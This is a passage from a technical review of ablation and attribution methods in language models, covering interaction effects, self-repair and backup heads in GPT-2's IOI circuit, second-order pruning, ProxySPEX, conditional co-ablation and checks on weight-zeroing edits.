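Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the removal effect the natural indirect effect and the restoration effect the pure indirect effect. The removal effect equals the restoration effect plus an interaction term, INT, which measures how much the component's effect depends on what the rest of the network is processing. A leave-one-out score computed by patching always includes this term.

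They also prove a limit on its size:

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · max‖H‖.

Here δ_M is the difference between the component's outputs on the two prompts, and δ_B is the same difference for everything that reaches that point in the stream by another route. H is the Hessian of the output with respect to the stream, and its norm is the largest curvature in any direction. INT is zero if either difference is zero or if everything downstream is linear. In six IOI heads, INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance between each head's clean and patched values.

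The two directions of patching rank heads almost identically when the prompts are very similar, but hardly agree at all on some other tasks.

| Task | Model | Change in the corrupted prompt | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | GPT-2 small | One word, between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | The two names swapped | 0.919 |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | Last two digits of the first year become 01 | 0.513 |
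| IOI | GPT-2 small | Three unrelated names | 0.509 |
| IOI | GPT-2 medium | Three unrelated names | 0.15 |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 XL | Last two digits of the first year become 01 | 0.10 |

Using only very similar prompts can hide relevant components. Swapping the two names leaves one name repeated, so the heads that detect repetition respond in much the same way to both prompts. The removal ranking would then leave all four of the circuit's induction heads out of the top 26, though one of them, L5H5, ranks second when three unrelated names are used instead.

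Artificial test networks can also make interactions look rarer than they are in trained models. Tracr, a tool that compiles a program into transformer weights, stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction in 99 of 129 such networks, so a method that works on these networks may still fail on a trained model.

Four heads from GPT-2 small show how much the two effects can differ. The numbers are changes in the IOI margin, averaged over 1,000 pairs of prompts.

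| Head | Role | Removal effect | Restoration effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 0.29 | 2.58 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | −0.47 | 1.09 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 1.08 | 0.02 |
| L8H6 | S-Inhibition | 1.21 | −0.02 |

Removing head L9H6 from the intact network raises the margin, so the head ranks 142nd of 144 by removal, but it ranks second by restoration. L5H5 and L8H6 matter when removed, but restoring either one alone has no effect, because each depends on information that the corrupted prompt does not contain or on other heads that remain corrupted. Ranking heads by only one of these effects will therefore miss some that matter.

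### Interactions inside the IOI circuit

In the circuit that Wang and colleagues describe, duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Four S-Inhibition heads (S for the sentence's subject) carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it directs the name movers' attention away from "John". The name movers then copy "Mary", while two negative name movers lower the logit of the name they attend to. These roles let Vaidyanathan and colleagues connect the interaction terms to known causes.

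**Serial dependence.** The four S-Inhibition heads depend on nine heads from the detection step, and all 36 pairs between the two sets are less than additive. The interaction terms (joint effect minus the sum of the single effects) range from −0.004 to −0.503. The largest is for L5H5 and L8H6, whose single effects sum to 2.30 but whose joint effect is 1.79. If these two heads acted only through a route that needs both, their joint effect would be no larger than the bigger single effect, 1.21, so each must also contribute by other routes. The thirteen heads' single effects sum to 7.09, and the 36 interaction terms sum to −3.49, about half that size.

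Ablating L10H2, a backup head, lowers the margin by 0.05 in the intact network and by 0.31 once the three name movers are off, which gives an interaction term of +0.26. The effects of two other backup heads grow by 0.10 and 0.07. But the effects of L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0, three of the four backups that most resemble name movers, barely change. Wang and colleagues selected the eight backups by a threshold on their direct effect after the name movers were off, and did not test whether each head's importance had grown.

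A head's effect can change sign when other heads are ablated. Ablating L11H2, one of the eight backup heads, raises the margin by 0.36 in the intact network but lowers it by 0.24 when the name movers are off. This change accounts for more than half of the total growth in the eight backups' effects. Ablating the negative name mover L10H7 likewise raises the margin by 1.25 in the intact network but lowers it by 0.27 when the name movers are off. An editor who adds either head to an ablation group to raise the margin could therefore lower it instead if the group also contains the name movers.

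The sign of an interaction term does not identify its cause. Ablating the S-Inhibition head L8H6 halves the harm done by L10H7, from −1.25 to −0.62, presumably because L10H7 then has less signal to counteract. This dependence is serial, like the one between L5H5 and L8H6, but the interaction term is positive because the later head is harmful. For the same reason, all eight pairs of an S-Inhibition head and a negative name mover have more than additive effects.

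Many of these terms cancel across the whole circuit. The removal effects of its 26 heads sum to 5.66, only about a fifth more than the 4.75 drop in the margin when all of them are ablated together. This agreement would be poor evidence that the effects also add up in smaller groups within the circuit.

Ablating a larger group does not always do more damage. Ablating all 144 heads lowers the margin by 3.68, less than ablating only the 26 in the circuit. The other 118 heads lower it by 1.44 when ablated alone, but their interaction with the circuit is −2.52. They help the model choose the right name when the circuit is intact but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is ablated, so ablating them as well raises the margin by 1.08. The result held for 860 of the 1,000 pairs of prompts, so a few unusual sentences can't explain it.

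### Self-repair

Backup and sign reversal are both forms of self-repair. Wang and colleagues first saw self-repair in 2022, when they ablated the name movers in GPT-2 and found that other heads began to copy the name. They suspected that training with dropout had made GPT-2 able to work with parts missing.

In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla trained without dropout, so dropout is not a necessary cause. On 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport an athlete plays, they replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. Often a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer. In one example, layer 20 made up for much of the loss of layer 18. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, the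 two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Part of the effect needs no special reaction to damage, although the name suggests one. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) shows that the negative name mover L10H7 also acts on ordinary text. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, as with "love" after "All's fair in love and", the head attends to that word and lowers its logit. If an ablation removes the prediction, the head stops lowering the logit. On the IOI task, the two negative name movers account for 39% of the self-repair that follows ablation of the name movers.

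A later component that cancels part of what earlier ones contribute is like component B from the linear example, with a negative w. If it cancels 70%, ablating an earlier component with a contribution of 1 does damage of only 0.3. Ablating two such components together does damage of 0.6, so they are additive despite the self-repair, like the name movers without their backups. Adding the cancelling component to the group makes it more than additive, because the joint effect stays at 0.6 while the cancelling component's single effect of −1.4 lowers the sum of the single effects to −0.8.

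Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair more widely in 2024, ablating individual heads in several model families on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the actual change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair occurred when many of the late heads were ablated, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better after the ablation than before.

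Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalisation restores around 30% of a head's direct effect, though they treat this figure as a rough indication. A few neurons in later MLP layers also accounted for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, the most helpful neuron made up for at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases studied. The neurons differed between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no single neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of tokens. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism.

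Later results suggest that normalisation matters less when researchers measure a margin than a single logit. Gong and colleagues held normalisation fixed during the IOI ablations, and the backups kept about 80% of their growth. This fits the formula, in which normalisation multiplies the whole measured output, so a 2% rescaling adds 0.2 to a logit of 10 but only 0.05 to a margin of 2.57.

Gong and colleagues also showed that the backups' response affects the answer. Turning off the name movers raised the backups' direct contribution to the margin from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their original outputs prevented this response and lowered the margin by 0.57. The response also grew steadily as more name movers were removed, which one would not expect if the backups switched on only when the circuit failed.

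#### Recent and larger models

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested whether the response is gradual in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. The models had to judge whether a statement was true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried more than half of the difference between the two verdicts. Ahmad and colleagues varied these neurons' signal gradually with a dose λ, where 1 is the normal value, −1 is the value on the opposite statement and 0 is halfway between. They then measured what other neurons and directions contributed to the right verdict at each dose. The contribution followed a straight line:

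E(λ) = own + γλ.

Of 81 directions that the core neurons could influence, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these directions, so they opposed the core neurons in the normal network and opposed them less as the signal weakened. The other 16 had positive slopes and passed the signal on. The slope has the same role as w in the linear example. A negative slope implies that the effects of the direction and the core are more than additive, and a positive slope implies that they are less than additive. The match with the linear example is approximate because Ahmad and colleagues' ablations insert values that also depend on the dose.

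The lines predicted the response at intermediate doses with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. They stopped fitting beyond λ = −1, where the response levelled off. Ordinary ablation sets a neuron to zero, which corresponds to a different dose on each prompt, sometimes far outside the range where the line fits. These differences could explain some of the variation between prompts that Rushing and Nanda saw.

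Ahmad and colleagues argue that a constant opposing influence explains self-repair in general. Their evidence supports this for one task and for directions chosen because their effects on the vocabulary were easy to interpret. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten IOI heads they could test followed a line with a negative slope. But even when the influence is steady, the effects of the core neurons may not add up. In the models with two core neurons, slightly weakening both signals changed the other directions by more than the sum of the two separate changes.

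In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a related pattern on ordinary text without ablating anything. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tends to partly reverse what the previous layer wrote to the residual stream. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs was about −0.2, where −1 means opposite directions and 0 means unrelated ones. The pattern was absent early in pretraining and grew stronger later.

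To test whether the later layer was responding to the earlier one, Patrawala and colleagues rescaled the earlier layer's output before it reached the later layer. Doubling the output strengthened the reversal. Removing it often made the later layer write in the same direction as the missing output, partly replacing it. Between removal and doubling, the response was close to linear. This suggests that components in neighbouring layers of these models will often interact, and that the sign of the interaction depends on whether the later layer reverses or reinforces the particular contribution. Both happen, since only some directions were reversed and others grew stronger.

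GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models do not show this reversal between neighbouring layers. GPT-2 small still has backup heads on the IOI task, so the reversal can't be the only source of self-repair. Someone editing a newer model can't assume that its interactions will have the same size or sign as those measured in GPT-2 small.

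## Choosing a group with interactions taken into account

An editor who expects components to interact can try to account for this when choosing the group. Most networks have far too many combinations of components to test them all, so each method measures or estimates only some of the interactions.

### The cost of testing combinations

Butler and colleagues needed about 1.7 seconds to test one ablated version of Llama 3.1 8B on 120 multiple-choice questions. At that speed, these searches of the model's 1,024 attention heads would take:

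| What the editor ablates | Ablations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Random sets, analysed with a Lasso | 300 | 9 minutes |
| Every head once | 1,024 | 29 minutes |
| Every head again after each of five choices | 5,120 | 2.4 hours |
| Every pair of heads | 523,776 | 10 days |
| Every trio of heads | 178 million | 10 years |

Re-scoring after each choice takes about N × k ablations to choose a group of k from N components. Testing every pair takes N(N − 1)/2 ablations, or 258 million for the 22,720 filters of a ResNet-50. Testing pairs within a shortlist is much faster, since 50 heads form only 1,225 pairs. But a shortlist based on single effects leaves out dormant backups, whose interactions matter most.

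Re-scoring takes less time if several components are removed in each round. *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) describes this for models in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. It treats each such set as one component and removes as many per round as a layer originally had. Llama 3.1 8B has 256 of these components, eight per layer. Removing 64 of them would take 14,368 evaluations one at a time, but 1,824 in rounds of eight. However, components removed in the same round were all scored while the others were still in place. If either of two components is enough on its own, both look useless at that point, so a method that removes the least useful components can delete both at once.

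### Second-order pruning

Researchers who shrink networks faced the same problem decades ago. *Optimal Brain Damage* showed that one can often delete half of a network's weights, or more, and have it work as well as before. The method estimates the damage from the slopes and curvature of the loss, the error that training minimises:

damage ≈ Σ gᵢδᵢ + ½ Σ hᵢᵢδᵢ² + Σ hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ.

Here δᵢ is the change in weight i, gᵢ is the slope of the loss, hᵢⱼ is an entry of the Hessian, and the last sum covers each pair once. Deleting a weight means δᵢ = −wᵢ. After training, the slopes are close to zero, so the first sum disappears. Optimal Brain Damage also drops the last sum, which contains all the interactions, and gives each weight the score

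½hᵢᵢwᵢ².

Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second Order Derivatives for Network Pruning*, kept the cross terms. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, deletes one weight at a time and adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the loss. The damage after the best adjustment is

wᵢ² / (2[H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ),

where [H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ is a diagonal entry of the inverse of the Hessian.

The cross terms can change which two weights an editor should delete. Suppose weights A, B and C all equal 1, h_AA = h_BB = 2, h_CC = 1, and the only nonzero cross term is h_AB = −1.8. A cross term like this arises when A and B multiply inputs that nearly cancel each other.

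| Weights deleted | Damage without cross terms | Damage with cross terms |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| A and C | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| B and C | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Optimal Brain Damage deletes C and one of the other two, which does more than seven times the damage of deleting A and B. Re-scoring after each deletion would not help, because it would still delete C first. Deleting C alone does 0.5 damage, compared with 1 for deleting A or B alone. Optimal Brain Surgeon gives A a score of 0.19, because B can shrink from 1 to 0.1 to compensate. Deleting B then adds 0.01.

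Hassibi and Stork tested their method on a small network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The method deleted the correct weights in every case, unlike Optimal Brain Damage or deleting the smallest weights.

Yu, Serra and colleagues (2022), in *The Combinatorial Brain Surgeon*, choose all the weights at once. They look for the k weights that minimise

½ Σᵢ Σⱼ hᵢⱼwᵢwⱼxᵢxⱼ,

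where xᵢ is 1 if weight i goes and 0 if it stays. Finding the exact minimum is infeasible for a large network, so they use an approximate search and then update the remaining weights in a single pass. Their selection did better than other methods when they removed a large share of the weights. *Scalable iterative pruning of large language and vision models* (2024) applies block coordinate descent to the same problem, which means optimising the choice for one block of weights at a time. It also points out that the formula omits higher-order terms on the assumption that the deleted weights are small. Editors who ablate the most important components can't rely on that assumption.

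An editor would need to change the objective too. The slopes of the training loss are near zero, but the slopes of a margin usually aren't, so the single effects have to stay in the formula. One suitable objective is

Σ D(i)xᵢ + Σ I(i, j)xᵢxⱼ,

computed on the target examples, minus a multiple of the same quantity on the reference examples. Everything in it is measurable for a shortlist.

#### Interactions within a layer

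For components in one layer, it is possible to estimate all the pairwise terms without any ablations. *Correlation-Aware Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) does this for the channels that feed a weight matrix. If channel i has activation yᵢ and the matrix multiplies it by the column wᵢ, then removing a set of channels changes the output by the sum of yᵢwᵢ over the set. The average squared size of this change is the sum, over all i and j in the set, of

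Qᵢⱼ = (wᵢ · wⱼ) × average(yᵢyⱼ).

The greedy search repeatedly removes the channel that adds the least to this total. With the set S already removed, channel i adds Qᵢᵢ + 2 Σ Qᵢⱼ, where the sum covers every j in S. A channel whose effect cancels that of a removed channel therefore becomes a good candidate for removal. To choose attention heads, the method adds up the entries of Q that belong to each pair of heads.

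Building Q takes work proportional to the square of the number of channels, but the paper reports that the whole procedure is still efficient in practice. The main limitation for editing is that Q measures only the change in one layer's output. It doesn't measure whether later layers use that output, or whether a backup component elsewhere responds to the removal.

### ProxySPEX

ProxySPEX (Butler et al., 2025) estimates interactions of any order from random ablations, without testing particular pairs. It uses a proxy for the network that takes little compute to run, and searches the proxy for a good group of components, such as attention heads.

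1. **Random masks.** Draw random subsets of heads to keep, with every subset equally likely, so that about half the heads are off each time. Zero the others and record the model's accuracy.
2. **Boosted trees.** Train a series of decision trees to predict the accuracy from the mask. Each tree asks a sequence of questions of the form "is this head on?", and each new tree corrects the errors that remain.
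3. **Interaction coefficients.** Convert the trees into an explicit formula with one coefficient per set of heads. Keep the largest coefficients and, if it improves predictions on held-out masks, re-estimate them by regression.
4. **Integer program.** Use the formula to find the best set of a given size.

A decision tree can represent an interaction that a sum of scores can't. For example, it can reproduce the either-suffices pair exactly. The tree first checks whether A is on and, if so, predicts 1. If A is off, it checks B and predicts 1 if B is on and 0 if it is off.

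The formula in step 3 has the form

f(S) = Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| · F(T),

where S is the set of heads kept and the sum covers all sets T. For the pair, F is 3/4 for the empty set and −1/4 for {A}, {B} and {A, B}. Across random masks, the terms of this formula are uncorrelated, so dropping the small ones does little harm to the predictions. In tests on text and images, about 200 coefficients were enough.

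For the search, Butler and colleagues rewrite the formula as a sum of values for sets that are present. For the pair, these values are 1 for A, 1 for B and −1 for A and B together. The integer program has a variable y for each set, which is 1 if the model keeps every head in that set and 0 otherwise. It multiplies each set's value by its variable and adds up the results. Constraints force y_AB to be 1 when y_A and y_B are both 1, and 0 otherwise.

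Suppose a third head, C, adds 0.3 regardless of the others, and an editor wants to remove two heads to do the most damage. Leave-one-out scores are 0, 0 and 0.3, so C comes first and the behaviour survives at 1.0. Minimising

y_A + y_B − y_AB + 0.3y_C

with only one head kept removes A and B, which leaves 0.3.

#### The assumption of hierarchy

With only a few thousand masks, the trees can't cover every combination. They find an interaction by first splitting on one of its members, which works well if smaller subsets of a group with a large interaction also have large effects. Butler and colleagues call this structure hierarchical and checked for it with words in film reviews and with patches and words in captioned images. When a group had one of the largest coefficients, on average over 80% of the subsets made by removing one member also had large coefficients.

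Either-suffices pairs meet this condition, even though their leave-one-out scores are zero. Each component matters when the other is off, as it is in about half the random masks, so the coefficients for A and B alone are as large as the one for the pair. Larger groups of backups are much harder to find. If any one of ten heads is enough, each coefficient for the group has a size of only 1/1,024, and all ten heads are off in about five of 5,000 masks. The trees also did poorly on artificial functions that Butler and colleagues built with interactions among five features and no effects for smaller subsets.

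#### Pruning heads in Llama 3.1 8B

Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on high-school US history questions from MMLU. They used 120 questions to choose heads and the other 111 to test the result. They studied three blocks of three layers, with 96 heads each, and evaluated 5,000 masks per block, which took about two and a half hours on one H100 GPU. They wanted to keep accuracy high while removing heads, so they used the integer program to maximise the predicted accuracy.

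In all three blocks and at all three group sizes, the sets chosen by ProxySPEX scored higher on the test questions than those chosen by a Lasso fitted to random ablations. They also beat the best of 5,000 random sets. Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, accounted for a larger share of the formula in the later layers.

The consistency across nine comparisons is encouraging, but the test is noisy. With 111 questions and an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is over 4 points. Butler and colleagues also scaled up the outputs of the layer's remaining heads to compensate for the zeroed ones, doubling them when half the heads were off. An editor who zeroes a few heads without this scaling may find different interactions.

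#### An additive method with fewer evaluations

Bair and colleagues compared their Lasso method, which ignores interactions, with ProxySPEX at finding mathematics heads in Llama 3.1 8B. They ablated the top five heads from each method and recorded the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Method | Heads searched | Evaluations | GSM8K | Arithmetic | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
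| ProxySPEX | 96 | 500 | −41.9 | −61.2 | +4.7 |
| Lasso | 1,024 | 300 | −41.1 | −61.2 | −1.1 |
| Lasso | 1,024 | 100 | −34.1 | −46.1 | −1.0 |

Bair and colleagues conclude that modelling interactions is unnecessary for this purpose. Their result supports using an additive method first, but it is weak evidence about ProxySPEX. Limited computing power restricted them to 500 evaluations, a tenth of what Butler and colleagues used for a block of this size. The smallest budget in Butler and colleagues' tests on text and images was 2n log₂ n masks for n features, or 1,264 for 96 heads. ProxySPEX's advantage over the Lasso also grew as they added masks.

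On the other hand, ProxySPEX had a much easier search because it covered only layers 14 to 16, which contain L15H13 and L16H21, the two heads responsible for most of the damage. The Lasso had to find them among all 1,024 heads. The results also vary from run to run. Elsewhere in the paper, the Lasso with 300 evaluations lowered GSM8K accuracy by 11 points more, on average, than in this comparison.

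The task favours an additive method. The combined effect of L15H13 and L16H21 is smaller than the sum of their individual effects, but each individual effect is large, so both rank near the top by simple scores. A comparison on a behaviour with strong backups would be more informative.

### Conditional co-ablation

An editor who already has part of a group can search for its backups directly. Gong and colleagues introduced conditional co-ablation (July 2026) for this purpose. It measures how much each component's effect grows once a given set S is off. Write z(M) for the network's logits after ablation of the set M. The score of component u is

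E[z(S) − z(S ∪ {u})] − E[z(∅) − z({u})].

E measures the size of a change v in the logits as the average of vᵀFv, which is approximately twice the KL divergence when v is small. The score is u's effect with S off minus its effect in the intact network. A backup component that has an effect only when S is off gets a high score, while a component that matters equally in both states gets zero.

Each candidate needs two ablations, one with S on and one with S off. If S is the three name movers in GPT-2 small, testing the other 141 heads takes 283 runs, including one with only the name movers off. Testing each candidate with each name mover separately would take 567 runs and would miss interactions among three or more heads. A full scan of 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B, with 48 prompts, took six minutes.

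#### Why intact-state scores miss a backup

Gong and colleagues' proof uses a small example. Let q be 1 when the primary components are on and 0 when they are off. Let a be the activation of a backup, and let n be the activation of a component that does nothing. Both activations are 1 in the intact network, and the output is

q + (1 − q)a.

This is the either-suffices formula with different letters, so in the intact network the backup has a gradient of 0 and no effect when ablated. The useless component has the same activation, gradient and effect, so any score computed from these three measurements must be the same for both components. But once the primary components are off, the output equals a, and ablating the backup removes it.

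The proof covers only scores that treat each component separately in the intact network. It doesn't apply to regression on random ablations or Shapley values, which also use networks with parts missing, or to comparisons between components. Gong and colleagues found that one such comparison, ranking heads by how closely their activity follows that of the name movers, worked almost as well as conditional co-ablation on the IOI task and required no ablation.

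#### Finding the IOI backups

Gong and colleagues tested whether different scores rank the eight known backup heads above the other 133 candidates. They report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen head from the other 133. A random ranking would have an expected AUC of 0.5.

| How the effect is measured | Intact network | Name movers off | Growth between the two |
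|---|---|---|---|
| Ablating each head | 0.603 | 0.758 | 0.941 |
| Attribution patching | 0.650 | 0.767 | 0.911 |
| AtP\* | 0.665 | 0.779 | 0.938 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the two states. Even attribution patching reaches 0.911 this way. It needs only a forward and a backward pass in each state, so it is practical for networks with too many neurons to ablate one by one.

The ranking had an AUC of 0.941, but only four of the top eight heads and about six of the top 20 were known backups. Dividing the two effects instead of subtracting them put all eight known backups in the top 20, though division becomes unstable when a head's intact effect is near zero.

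To test whether the method depends on removing the right heads, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the margin and total change to the output. Using these sets as S lowered the AUC to about 0.40. The backups therefore respond to the loss of the name movers rather than to damage in general. Using only one of the three name movers as S still gave an AUC of 0.94, but adding four unrelated heads to the correct set lowered it to 0.74.

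Ablating backup heads can reduce accuracy less than ablating other heads. Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers together with eight other heads. The model still chose the right name on 71% of prompts when the eight were the known backups, and on 78% when they were the top eight from conditional co-ablation. Accuracy fell to 18% when they were the top eight from AtP\*, which included none of the known backups. Ablating the AtP\* heads also changed predictions on unrelated text over three times as much as ablating those from conditional co-ablation, so the AtP\* heads probably include some that the model needs for many kinds of text.

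The joint damage from switching off a group S and a candidate u equals the damage from switching off S plus the damage added by switching off u once S is off. An editor who wants the largest joint effect should rank candidates by this added damage, as greedy selection does. Growth is the added damage minus the effect u had in the intact network, so ranking by growth ignores the importance a head already had. Growth is more useful for finding out why a behaviour survived an edit.

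#### Other mechanisms and models

Only the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small has a documented list of backups, so Gong and colleagues needed other tests elsewhere. For four kinds of heads in GPT-2 small, they ablated the heads, held each remaining head at its output from the intact model, and measured how much further performance fell. The further drop shows how much of the repair each head does. The growth scores correlated positively with this measure in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

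They then tested eight other models on copying repeated tokens. In each, they removed the four strongest induction heads together with ten more heads chosen by one of several scores. The table shows the damage relative to removing the same four heads and ten random ones.

| Model | Conditional co-ablation | Single ablation | AtP\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1.88 | 2.04 | 1.89 |
| Pythia-410M | 6.57 | 6.56 | 4.41 |
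| Pythia-1.4B | 4.98 | 3.94 | 3.76 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 4.60 | 8.76 | 7.68 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.99 | 2.74 | 2.12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.46 | 3.15 | 22.36 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2.80 | 2.55 | 3.52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.89 | 3.82 | 2.11 |

Conditional co-ablation beat random selection in every model, but it beat both intact-state scores in only four of the eight, and two of those wins were tiny. With each model family weighted equally, it averaged 6.70, compared with 6.86 for AtP\*. Its large advantage on the IOI task therefore did not carry over to this test. One possible reason is that the remaining copying heads were already active in the intact models, so ordinary scores could find them. The test also scores groups by total damage, which growth doesn't measure.

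#### The first set has to come from elsewhere

Conditional co-ablation starts from a set S, and Gong and colleagues treat finding S as a separate problem. An editor can use a group chosen with any other score as S. If that group contains the wrong heads, the list of backups will probably be wrong too.

The method can also miss backups that can replace each other. Suppose any one of A, B and C is enough, and S contains only A. Ablating B then has no effect because C still works, and vice versa, so both score zero. Backups that are already partly active, as in GPT-2 small, are easier to find. In that case, the editor can add the best candidates to S and repeat the scan, reusing the measurements from the intact network.

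### A correction for dependence between layers

Turning off neurons in early layers changes the scores of neurons in later layers. Re-scoring each layer in turn would account for this, but it needs repeated forward and backward passes. *Attribution-Based Sparse Activation in Large Language Models* (Song, Yin et al., MLSys 2026) instead adds a correction to every score in advance. The goal is to save computation by turning off the least useful neurons for each token.

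Their starting score is the gradient times the neuron's output. For a neuron with output xᵢ in a layer where the gradient with respect to neuron k is gₖ, the corrected score is

xᵢgᵢ + ½|xᵢ| · √(Σ gₖ²),

where the sum covers all neurons in the layer. The correction comes from a bound on the error. Turning off neuron i may change which neurons in a later layer have the lowest scores, so a choice based on the old scores is worse than one based on the new scores. Song and colleagues derive a limit of |xᵢ|√(Σ gₖ²) on this loss and use half of it, because the errors they measured in Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, averaged 0.467 of the limit.

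Suppose the square root is 1 for a layer with many neurons. Neuron A has an output of 0.1 and a gradient of 0.5, and neuron B has an output of 2 and a gradient of 0.01. Their original scores are 0.05 and 0.02, so B is removed first. Their corrected scores are 0.10 and 1.02, so A is removed first instead.

Song and colleagues compared the scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite false answers. They used BLEU to measure how closely the models' answers matched the reference answers. The table shows the results with half of the neurons active.

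| Model | All neurons active | Gradient × output | Output size alone | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 33.9 | 22.5 | 25.3 | 29.6 |
| Gemma 2B | 10.7 | 1.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| MobiLlama 0.5B | 5.5 | 1.1 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 26.5 | 4.2 | 13.6 | 24.5 |

Dependence between layers may not fully explain why the corrected score works much better. The square root is the same for every neuron in a layer, so the correction adds a fixed multiple of the neuron's output size, and output size alone did better than gradient times output in all four models. The original score also keeps its sign, so the neurons with the lowest scores include those with large negative effects, and turning these off can change the model's output a lot. The correction keeps many of them from being turned off. Testing other mixtures of the two scores would help separate these explanations.

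The bound also depends on strong assumptions. The appendix to *Attribution-Based Sparse Activation in Large Language Models* assumes that turning off a neuron changes all the later scores in the same direction, which was true of about 94% to 95% of neurons in Phi-2. It also assumes that gradients within the ablated layer stay the same, which leaves out interactions between neurons in that layer. Finally, the proof assumes that the scores in any two layers have the same total. This holds if doubling one layer's outputs exactly doubles the other's, which is generally not true of transformer layers.

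The correction doesn't depend on which other neurons are off, so it can't identify backups or predict a group's joint effect. It is best seen as a safety margin for neurons with large outputs. In a targeted edit, it could help protect the reference examples. The appendix suggests that it matters most for MLP neurons, because a layer of 10,240 neurons has far more near the threshold than a layer of 32 heads, and a small error can change which neurons are removed.

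### When modelling interactions repays its cost

Ablating all of a group's components together measures their joint effect directly, without an interaction model. Modelling interactions helps when there are too many candidate groups to ablate.

An additive ranking is usually enough for a small group whose members have clear individual effects. For the mathematics heads in Llama 3.1 8B, re-scoring after each choice did somewhat more damage than one-shot selection but took five times as many evaluations. The extra evaluations are worthwhile when a run takes seconds and a difference of a few points matters.

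If ablating the top-ranked components barely changes the behaviour, backup components are a likely cause, and the natural next step is to re-score the remaining components once with the top-ranked ones ablated. Re-scoring with gradients adds only a few passes, while ablating each remaining component again takes about as long as the original scan. Both methods use compute much more efficiently than testing all pairs, because they focus on interactions with components the editor already plans to remove.

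ProxySPEX makes more sense when an editor wants to remove a large share of a block of about 100 components and can run thousands of evaluations. Covering all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B in blocks of up to three layers would take 11 searches and 55,000 evaluations, or about 26 hours at 1.7 seconds per evaluation. It would still miss interactions between blocks. With only a few hundred evaluations, the Lasso is the better choice because there is too little data to estimate many interactions.

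## Checking an edit before relying on it

Attribution scores only estimate what an edit will do, so an editor still has to test the edited network. A sensible order is to measure the joint effect on new target examples, compare it with the effect of matched random groups, look for damage to other abilities, try the edit on other data, and repeat the procedure on a second model. Eswar and colleagues ran all five kinds of check on edits that make language models refuse harmful requests. Their edits set rows of weight matrices to zero, without further training. Each row produces one number in a layer's output.

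### Top-ranked and bottom-ranked rows

Before editing anything, Eswar and colleagues tested the scores by zeroing the 30% of rows that each one ranked lowest. In a separate run, they zeroed the 30% it ranked highest, which should do far more damage. They call the difference the validity gap:

validity gap = perplexity without the top rows − perplexity without the bottom rows.

The intact Llama 3.1 8B has a perplexity of 10.6 on the test text.

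| Score | Bottom 30% zeroed | Top 30% zeroed | Validity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 98 | 1,400,000 | 1,400,000 |
| AttnLRP | 830 | 8,320,000 | 8,320,000 |
| Wanda | 360,000 | 976,000 | 616,000 |
| Random order | 762,000 | 645,000 | −117,000 |

Wanda has a large positive gap, but zeroing the rows it ranks as least important ruins the model. Guessing evenly among Llama 3's roughly 128,000 tokens would give a perplexity of about 128,000, and both of Wanda's ablations left the model with a higher perplexity than that. The difference between two such large perplexities means little, so the perplexity after zeroing the lowest-ranked rows is a better basis for comparing attribution scores.

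Wanda's ranking is even more stable than the one from average activation, which also picked out the wrong rows. Wanda's rankings from 8 and from 128 text samples had a correlation of 0.9998, because Wanda combines weight sizes, which are fixed, with average input sizes, which barely change. More data made the result worse, with perplexity after zeroing the bottom rows rising from 197,000 with 8 samples to 360,000 with 128. Wanda's ranking was negatively correlated with the rankings from integrated gradients (−0.58) and AttnLRP (−0.43).

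A stable ranking shows that sampling noise is small, but not that the score measures the effect of an ablation. Wanda was designed to compare individual weights, so its failure on whole rows isn't evidence against using it for that.

### The joint effect on new examples

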